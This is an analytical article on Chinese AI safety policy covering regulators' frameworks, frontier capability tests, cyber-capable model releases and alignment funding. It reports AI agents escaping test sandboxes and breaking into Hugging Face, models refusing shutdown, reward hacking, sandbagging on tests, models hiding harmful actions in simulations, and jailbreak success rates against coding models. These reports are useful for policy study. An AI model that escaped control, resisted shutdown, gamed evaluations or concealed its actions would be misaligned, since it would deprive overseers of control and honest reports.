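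By September 2026, the assumption about likelihood looked dated. CAICT itself had added loss of control and deception to its safety benchmark that February. Models escaped from test environments that summer, and TC260 wrote that models had already refused shutdown or intruded into real systems. Under CAICT's criteria, a serious risk belongs in the top group if current systems already show it.

CAICT, however, was ranking a more extreme risk than those incidents, that AGI becomes self-aware and permanently escapes human direction. An agent that escapes a sandbox to improve its test score is out of control for a time, and people may still be able to shut it down. The 2026 documents made CAICT's ranking out of date for agents, which TC260 now treats as a prominent risk. For the extreme scenario, the documents mostly recommend attention and study, much as CAICT did.

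### The arms control white paper

Three days after CAICT's report, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control. It describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use (civilian and military) chemicals as "increasingly prominent". The paper appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger, according to AI Safety in China. Its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues don't mention risks from AI.

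The white paper is good evidence that the central government was willing to endorse concern about AI and chemicals publicly, but poor evidence about its view of biology. TC260 had written about nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge only two months earlier, so it is doubtful that Beijing worried about chemical weapons and dismissed the other risks. The white paper may have focused on chemicals because China had a diplomatic achievement to report. It mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

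Another sign of hesitation about weapons is that CAICT's November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed their importance. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan said that Chinese experts and officials had long been more sceptical of these risks than Americans. He tentatively suggested that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, disagreed with this explanation. He pointed out that the Party plans obsessively for worst cases, and attributed its lack of concern to assumptions about what AI adds to existing capabilities. If Gewirtz is right, tests that convincingly show AI adds to those capabilities could change Chinese policy fairly quickly.

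### Priorities or expert opinion?

The framework's drafters include many of China's leading AI experts, so it may reflect their views more than those of the leaders who decide policy. Sheehan and Singer think it matters mostly for what Chinese institutions do with it. They read version 2.0 as a domestic roadmap for standards rather than a diplomatic gesture, noting that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and that some of those standards were in force by October 2025. Wen Yuheng, in 杭州网, likewise called version 3.0 a ruler with which regulators can measure companies, though it has no legal force.

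Carnegie's Sheehan and Singer are more cautious about how high a priority these risks are. Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, and they expected control of political content to remain the main concern. Sheehan asked people involved in version 2.0 what its passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda, but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

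In late 2025, when an expert committee of the World Internet Conference issued its report on threats to human survival, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, observed that official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. It concluded that experts, not top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risk there. That judgement needs some revision after Xi's Shanghai speech and Wang Lihong's warning. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters in September 2026 (in a story carried by The Standard) that Chinese and American experts largely agreed on the risks but differed in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

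There are also good reasons for scepticism. Leaders can repeat a phrase such as "under human control" for years without committing to anything, and the Reuters story on Channel NewsAsia described Chinese policymakers as generally treating AI as powerful but governable. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention support some of this doubt. They dealt with labelling AI-generated content, which fits the older concern with information far better than the newer concern with dangerous capabilities.

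Recent steps may change that record. In early 2026, officials created a working group on AI safety standards under Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Sheehan on ChinaTalk considers one of the Chinese organisations most concerned with safety. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on AI agent safety, which Tse expects to be the world's first. If the final text requires developers to prove that they can stop an agent that resists, it will be much stronger evidence of the government's priorities than another version of the framework.

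## Who tests Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, and what have the tests found?

A Chinese company must test a chatbot before offering it to the public, mainly for forbidden content. No general rule yet requires it to test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could escape its operators' control, so this testing is mostly voluntary. Much of the published work comes from CAICT, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. In 2025 they found poor safeguards against cyber misuse but no model at the worst level of danger. By August 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

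### The tests behind filing

A company that applies to the CAC for filing assesses its own service and submits a report. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out the method. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", then checks again after collecting the data. For the assessment, people read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the training data, and at least 96% must be compliant. The company also tests the model with questions from one bank, and uses another to check that it refuses the questions it should.

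An item counts as "compliant" if it contains none of the 31 risks listed in an appendix. CSET's translators note that some of these risks are familiar everywhere, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and breach of copyright, while others concern how a model should discuss China's political system and history.

The 2024 document mentions frontier risk in one sentence of its general provisions. Providers must pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and focus on the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This was remarkably direct for a Chinese regulatory text of early 2024. But the document's pass marks cover only its 31 listed risks, and it sets no test method or pass mark for the frontier risks, so a company could comply with that sentence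 just by paying attention to them.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, has since replaced this document. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the 5% limit on data sources, and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of those risks. It also requires companies to retest a model after updating it and to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

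The sentence on deception, self-replication and weapons is at least no longer prominent in the new standard. The standard has no chapter of general provisions, and the sentence does not appear in its introduction or in its rules on training data, model training and model output.

Adding weapons to the list of 31 risks would not fix this, because a 90% pass rate is the wrong kind of rule for weapons. The harm is limited if one answer in ten is rude or inaccurate, but a model that gives complete instructions for a nerve agent in one answer in a hundred would also pass easily, and the damage could be enormous. The filing tests also sample a model's answers to typed questions, while a frontier test has to establish what the model can do when a skilled person tries hard, with tools and several attempts, as an attacker would.

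Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft both documents, said in an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government".

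### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT began its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance that brings in companies. Its most informative published test covers 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT first released results in July 2025 and published them in full in November.

The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with malware. They gave the models tasks of different kinds, and AI Safety in China reports these results:

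| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Turn a plain-language request into code | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| The same, with advanced prompts designed to get around safeguards | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Explain code in words | Some errors, with less potential for misuse |

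CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It did not publicly name the two high-risk models, so a company choosing among the 15 could not use the result to avoid them.

The 32.7% figure is evidence that safeguards often failed, even against people without expertise, but not that a third of attacks would have worked. Code that runs in a test may fail against a patched, monitored network, and an amateur might have found similar code online.

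In late 2025, a model could often give a beginner working attack code, but the seven frontier models tested in PACEbench could not carry an attack through a defended network. PACEbench, which Shanghai AI Laboratory built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, put the models in simulated networks with several machines, uncertain targets and real defensive software. They completed some simple tasks with a single flaw but did much worse in complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall.

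Those results are now badly out of date. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing in on American frontier models at finding and exploiting security flaws.

CAICT narrowed its published results in 2025 to hallucinations and coding models, but widened its benchmark in February 2026. Besides deception and loss of control, the new version covers model self-awareness, misuse in dangerous fields, agents, and AI in sectors such as energy and finance. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. AI Safety in China reports that these agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. An agent could therefore pass a test of harmful content and still carry out a criminal's requests.

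For the next round, CAICT invited companies to register their products for testing in June and July 2026. It would then issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI's list includes security tests of coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms, as well as automated tests of agents. The categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would systematically test for the frontier risks it had added.

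Registration also affects who takes part, because a certificate is useful to companies that expect to do well, and those with worrying models can stay away.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

CAICT's ratings describe how risky a model is but do not commit anyone to act on them. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tried to link risk to action with a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published at the same time as the World AI Conference. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the framework sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks, and the two organisations also published an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on it.

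The framework uses two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, and a red line marks a level of risk that is intolerable. They divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model.
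- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The evaluators examined seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. They put every model in the green or yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, they could not rule out the yellow zone for most models.

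The biology and chemistry result deserves more attention than the reassuring finding that no model crossed a red line. A test can show fairly easily that a model answers expert questions about pathogens. Finding out whether those answers would help someone make a pathogen requires threat modelling and much more careful experiments, which the evaluators acknowledged they still needed. Until someone does that work, a "not red" result partly reflects missing evidence.

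In 2026 the laboratory's researchers updated the tests, adding more complex cyber scenarios and studying agents that expand their own memory and tools. They found that contaminating as little as 1–5% of a model's data could make it dishonest in unrelated areas. A developer could therefore make a model dishonest through careless data collection, and the CAC's checks on training data would probably miss the contamination because they screen for prohibited content.

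These methods are close to Western ones. The laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on the convergence. Similar methods make it easier to compare results across countries. But the framework has no legal force, so a developer would be free to release a model that fell in the red zone.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

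Concordia AI set up its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track models from 15 developers over time, since one-off tests cannot show whether the danger is growing. The platform gives each model a separate risk index for cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first edition, which covered models released in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The highest index reached by any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures track the worst model so far, so one careless release can raise them even if most developers are improving. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout, although they were among the most capable, so safeguards evidently offset capability in the index. The indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen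 and MiniMax families spiked early and then declined.

The 2026 editions were less encouraging. In May, Concordia AI wrote that its first-quarter results showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One plausible reason is that companies can reduce misuse by training models to refuse more requests, but refusals do little about a model that misbehaves while carrying out a legitimate task.

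Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests could explain some of the rise, since results from different versions are not always comparable. But a large real increase is easy to believe, given how quickly the models' cyber abilities grew that summer.

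### Could any of these bodies become an official tester?

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test frontier models. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

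*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions, along with advising the government. The association was not built to test models. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. In autumn 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. An NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government supports it. Singer and colleagues point out that forming a network spared the government from having to choose one of several competing institutions. But it also left none of them with clear responsibility for testing.

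Regulators can also turn a standard into an official test. On 20 March 2026, TC260 formed a working group devoted to AI safety, which it had previously handled in a group that also covered quantum computing. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs it. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security. The group therefore combines people who run frontier tests with people from bodies close to enforcement. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also suggested that countries might recognise one another's evaluation results.

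TC260's more modest priorities for 2026 cover grading AI applications, assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. None is a standard for testing whether a model can help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The work on agents could include some tests of control, but a model that only gives advice can also be dangerous.

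Shanghai's 2023 policy promised a "national-level" testing centre, which Concordia AI once thought might become the national tester. There is no visible sign that this has happened. In practice, Shanghai AI Laboratory now does the testing that matters for frontier risk, and its name is on the frontier evaluations published from the city. The policy expired in 2025, and it is unclear whether the city opened a separate centre, gave its work to the laboratory or let the plan lapse.

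Legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have also proposed a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would assess open-source AI together. They would sort models by capability and by how widely they spread, and reserve the most serious tier for highly capable models that could do great harm if misused. When they wrote, they did not think open-source models urgently needed regulation, but they warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

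### What companies promised

Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under the industry alliance that works with CAICT. The text closely followed the commitments developers from several countries had made at the Seoul AI summit that May. At the 2025 World AI Conference, companies repeated the promises under the new association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agents in February 2026.

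Chinese companies have a poor record of keeping such promises, as far as outsiders can judge. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. In December 2025, the *AI Safety Index*, in which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but found that companies' disclosures in general still fell short.

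Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey for its next edition, in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Neither did xAI or Mistral, so the lack of response was not limited to Chinese companies. A company that did not answer may still test carefully and keep the results to itself.

Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, found that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policies to protect whistleblowers. Their technical papers do describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. A common cause is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing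 an incident in someone else's systems. Since 2025, Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but the rules do not require them to tell the public.

### Staged releases in 2026

Companies' responses to worrying abilities in their own models are better evidence of restraint. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai extended the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting flaws.

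This surprise is a problem for any system that relies on approving projects in advance, as ethics review does. Z.ai got a large jump in a dangerous ability without a new or much larger base model, so a committee looking at the plan might well have treated it as a routine update.

During the two weeks, Z.ai arranged for selected security partners to evaluate the model, and it warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. It then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

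The delay gave defenders a useful head start, but it could not keep the model from attackers for long. Safeguards add little protection once the weights are public, because users can remove them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison.

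Z.ai also published a ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, claiming to list only those already public. It later removed the ledger and now intends to publish future findings through state databases, so outsiders have lost one way to see what the model can do.

Moonshot tried to remove the dangerous ability instead. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still beat its predecessor. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that it scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important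 cyber benchmark.

Filtering helped, but not much. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skills, and someone who can repair software already knows a good deal about how to break it. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

Other companies followed. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Withholding the weights gives Alibaba the most control over the model, but the company may also have had commercial reasons for doing so.

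It is hard to know how much of this was voluntary. China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on powerful cyber AI on 16 October, so companies releasing models after that had an obvious reason to look cautious. Z.ai acted two months earlier, so GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a company holding back on its own initiative. Moonshot's case is less clear because it announced its model just after the proposal, but it could hardly have filtered the data and trained a model of that size in a week.

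### What would change if release depended on a test?

A legal condition would most clearly improve coverage, because it would reach the companies that now ignore surveys and don't register for CAICT's tests. These may include the ones with most to hide. Z.ai chose the evaluators for GLM-5.3, decided how long they had and judged for itself when the model was ready. Under a binding rule, a regulator could have extended the two-week evaluation or refused to allow the release.

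The CAC could enforce such a rule through the existing filing process. TC260's 2024 requirements told companies that build on another firm's model to use one that has been through filing. If the CAC added a test of dangerous capabilities to filing, a developer whose model failed would be unable to offer its own chatbot in China and would lose many of its business customers there. Failing the test would not necessarily stop the developer from posting the weights online, so the rule would have to cover publication of weights explicitly.

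Officials would then need to decide what counts as failing. The October draft of the export controls is the closest China has come to defining this. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI with high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping closed test environments and copying itself. A company would need a licence to export a frontier model that has at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard.

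A model's size and computing power are easy to check but do not always show how dangerous it is. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far below two trillion, yet its hacking ability alarmed its own developer. Tests of ability measure the danger more directly, but they need agreed methods and people who can run them. For open-weight models, testers should also try to remove the safeguards before testing, because some users will. Otherwise, a model that refuses every dangerous request in its original form could pass and still be turned into a weapon within days.

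The draft controls what leaves the country, not what a company may release at home. Ding and Anderson quote Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, who thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. A government with that view might use a test to keep a dangerous model inside China for its own use, which would reduce the risk of misuse abroad without making the model safer. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that officials may also choose a graded system for open-weight models instead of a single pass mark.

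A strict test also has drawbacks, because a regulator that blocked every model with strong cyber skills would take tools away from the people trying to stop attacks. The Straits Times reports that after escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Staged access could ease this problem by giving vetted defenders the model first, and a law could set a longer and more closely supervised period than Z.ai chose.

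A compulsory test would also give developers a stronger reason to train models specifically to pass it. If billions of yuan depended on the score, a company might train its model to do badly on hacking tests while keeping the ability, or the model might learn to do this itself. TC260 already accepts that models can recognise a test and hide their abilities. Secret questions, outside testers and access to the model's internal workings would help, but a company's certificate would still be weaker evidence than it appeared.

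Finally, a condition on release would not prevent some accidents, because they happen during testing. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face escaped during cybersecurity testing, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the closed environment of the British institute examining it. A law that required more testing without setting standards for where and how laboratories test could create more opportunities for a dangerous model to escape.

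## What do governments do to support alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match human intentions and values. This includes working out how to train models that don't deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown, problems that tests can detect but not fix. The Chinese state supports alignment research mainly through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, and through state-backed laboratories that both study safety and build models. The grants that name alignment are small, and it is unclear how much the laboratories spend on it.

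### What Chinese documents mean by alignment

The usual phrase is "value alignment". In its first call for research on generative AI, at the end of 2023, the NSFC asked for alignment techniques that "conform to human value preferences" (符合人类价值观偏好) and make large models less harmful and more effective, but it did not specify whose values it meant.

The CAC's 2023 measures require Chinese chatbot providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, so the law partly determines which values their models are aligned with. Training that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes can also teach it to refuse questions about banned political subjects. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A grant for value alignment could therefore improve censorship,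 although the NSFC's clause refers only to human values.

At the other end of the range, alignment is tied to preventing loss of control over an advanced system, which is a much more serious problem than a chatbot expressing the wrong opinions. Concordia AI reported that TC260's January 2025 draft plan for AI safety standards proposed new standards on subjects including loss of control and "safety alignment".

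Chinese researchers are both testing current models against human values and studying how to supervise more advanced ones. In 2023, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released FLAMES, a benchmark that scores models on fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality. Its morality questions cover traditional Chinese virtues such as harmony, benevolence and courtesy. The best of 12 models, Anthropic's Claude, scored only 63%, according to Concordia AI. In March 2025, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu studied how people could supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. They had people judge a critique of the system's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. People often found this easier and judged more accurately, but current models were poor at critiquing their own work in this way.

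Few people seem to be working on an alignment target drawn from Chinese philosophy. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and kept asking whether anyone was writing a Confucian equivalent of the constitution that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character. He reports in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) that he found no one doing so. One professor told him that his colleagues were all engineers and hadn't studied philosophy. Labenz's impression was that Chinese researchers mostly want AI that reliably follows clear rules, which suits both regulators with a list of forbidden content and engineers worried about loss of control.

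### The research grants

One of the six research directions in the NSFC's 2023 call was value and safety alignment, according to a staff notice from HKBU, a Hong Kong university. Another was automatic evaluation of what models produce, which was only partly safety work because it covered accuracy, logic and the handling of long documents as well as harmlessness. The other four were about how generative models work, how to build and train them efficiently, and how to adapt them to particular industries.

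The NSFC planned six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan each. If each research direction received one, alignment and evaluation together received one million yuan. According to Sixth Tone, Concordia AI believed in early 2024 that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, and that it was too early to tell whether this programme marked a change.

A larger programme followed in 2024. Its topics include the theory of "intrinsic security and controllability in models" and methods for aligning generated content with ethical values, according to NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024). The summary lists both under decision-making in complex manufacturing, which is an unusual category for them. The projects run until 31 December 2026, and this is the most recent NSFC funding clearly tied to alignment.

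The table compares these two programmes with two NSFC calls from the same years. One is on integrated circuits, including hardware for large models, and the other, *2024年度国家自然科学基金委员会管理科学部专项项目指南* (2024), is on generative AI in business management. The totals were calculated by multiplication, except the one for integrated circuits, which is NSFC's own figure.

| Programme | Planned grants | Approximate total | Length |
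|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, including alignment and evaluation | 6 of 0.5 million yuan | 3 million yuan | 1 year |
| Data science and AI, including controllability and ethical alignment | 10–15 of 2–3 million yuan | 20–45 million yuan | 2 years |
| Integrated circuits | 7 of about 3 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 3 years |
| Generative AI in business management | About 5 of 2 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 4 years |

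Researchers studying marketing and product development with generative AI could expect four times as much per project as those studying alignment under the first call, though over a longer period. The NSFC awards roughly $4.5 billion a year in total, according to SCCEI's *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the whole 2023 call came to about 0.01% of that. Total funding for alignment is somewhat higher than these special calls suggest, because a professor can also study alignment under a grant with a broader title.

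One such broader programme concerns explainable AI. This research could help with control, since overseers can more easily catch a model pursuing the wrong goal if they can see how it reaches decisions. NSFC's *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告* (2023) described poor robustness and poor explainability as basic scientific problems of deep learning. But the programme's stated purpose was to support China's "dominant position" (主导地位) in international technological competition, and one of its three core questions was applying AI to science. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) announced a new round in January 2025.

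An NSFC call from early 2026 moved further toward applications. University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes it as part of a long-term effort to spread AI through the sciences, with many projects using generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The individual grants were again fairly modest, so small NSFC grants do not by themselves show that the state is neglecting a subject. Unlike alignment research, though, AI capability research also gets large sums from other sources.

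For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a fund for alignment research that has grown from over £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to £27 million. Its first round had 60 recipients. The £27 million is about 250 million yuan, more than five times the highest estimate for the NSFC's entire 2024 programme, of which alignment was one part. Some of the fund's money comes from companies, charities and Canadian public bodies.

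### The laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai

ChinaTalk's October 2026 essay *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* names Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), CAICT and TC260, all state or state-backed bodies, as China's four largest AI safety institutions. None of them works mainly on safety. BAAI, for example, trains its own models, so its safety researchers compete for resources with colleagues working to make those models more capable.

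Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to an exception. It has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026, while continuing to develop its InternLM models. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the laboratory's primary aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs.

It is hard to trace what the two city governments contribute to alignment research. Their published schemes support AI in general, such as Shanghai's billion yuan in vouchers and the computing subsidies of up to 300 million yuan a year proposed for Zhongguancun. A laboratory could perhaps use subsidised computing power for safety experiments, but the reported terms do not reserve any for that purpose. Shanghai's vouchers are worth over 300 times the NSFC's first call on generative AI. The comparison is rough, because the vouchers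 subsidise the use of AI while the NSFC call funds basic research, but it suggests that officials expect a greater return from AI use.

Local officials have also helped by bringing people together. In November 2023, a deputy director of the science commission in Shanghai's Xuhui district guided a forum on the safety and alignment of large models, attended by about 30 companies, laboratories and universities. Zhou Bowen's post as chair of TC260's working group on AI safety may matter more than a forum, because he can use it to turn Shanghai AI Laboratory's findings into standards for the whole industry, although the post comes from the national standards committee, not the city.

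Universities do much of the remaining work. In July 2026, Tsinghua University's College of AI opened an AI safety hub in Beijing. At the launch, which Labenz attended, speakers said they had modeled the hub on Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, and that they wanted to send Chinese researchers abroad and host foreign ones.

A researcher outside these institutions has few options. The NSFC's 2023 call required applicants to have a senior professional title and excluded postdoctoral researchers, students and anyone whose employer was not an approved host institution. Foreign charities cannot easily fund such researchers, because Chinese law requires the charities to register an office or work through an approved local partner, under the oversight of the public security authorities. ChinaTalk concludes that independent safety research has "basically no money" and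 that this is a bigger obstacle than any lack of concern about AI. The shortage matters for alignment because much of the field began in the West with small groups pursuing ideas that governments and companies then considered strange.

Some researchers sell safety work instead, but their customers pay mostly for help with products they already have. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, complained in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) that safety research still relies on finding and fixing flaws in systems after they are built.

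### What have the laboratories found?

In a March 2025 study, researchers from Tsinghua and the state-backed Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute gave AI agents high-stakes decisions, in scenarios such as a war or a pandemic, where being helpful could conflict with avoiding harm and being honest. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models. According to Concordia AI, many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning often did worse.

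The scenarios were artificial, and a model that behaves badly in a simulated war may behave differently with real equipment. But if reasoning ability makes deception more likely, developers can't count on alignment improving by itself as models become more capable.

In 2023, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University compared how 14 models answered open-ended safety questions with how they answered multiple-choice questions on the same subjects. The models did much better on the open-ended questions. The researchers called this "fake alignment" because the models seemed to have memorised what a safe answer looks like without understanding why it was safe. A government that paid for higher benchmark scores might therefore get models that had only learned how to score well on the benchmark.

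Those two studies identify problems, while X-Boundary, a 2025 method from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, is meant to fix one. It trains a model to separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly in its internal representations, so that an attacker can't coax it into a harmful answer over several messages and it doesn't refuse innocent questions. This helps against misuse but does little about an agent that deceives its own operator. It is unclear how much of the work in these three studies the NSFC's alignment grants paid for.

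### How much safety research does China produce?

Concordia AI publishes the best counts of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* found an average of six papers a month for most of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. The 2026 edition put the monthly figure at about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That edition identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, compared with 11 groups two years earlier. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

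The growth is large enough that it is probably real, but the counts have limits. Concordia AI's 2024 method included preprints, covered everything from alignment to watermarking, and left out safety research on smaller models. A paper on detecting deepfakes therefore counted as much as one on supervising superhuman AI. A group qualified as "key" if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three such papers, which measures activity more than quality. The total number of AI papers has also grown, so safety may not be getting a larger share of researchers' attention.

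Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month, so China could be almost level or several times behind.

### Should safety get a fixed share of research money?

Three of China's most prominent AI experts, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an international paper of October 2023 that asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The next month, Concordia AI suggested that China and the United States could discuss raising the share of government and industry funding that goes to safety. Legal scholars have instead proposed tax credits for safety spending in their drafts of a national AI law.

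A minimum share guarantees very little if it applies to a tiny budget. Two of the six directions in the NSFC's 2023 call concerned alignment and evaluation, so by a generous count the call already met the one-third target, but it did so with about a million yuan. The minimum would also have to apply to the large sums, including computing subsidies and companies' own research.

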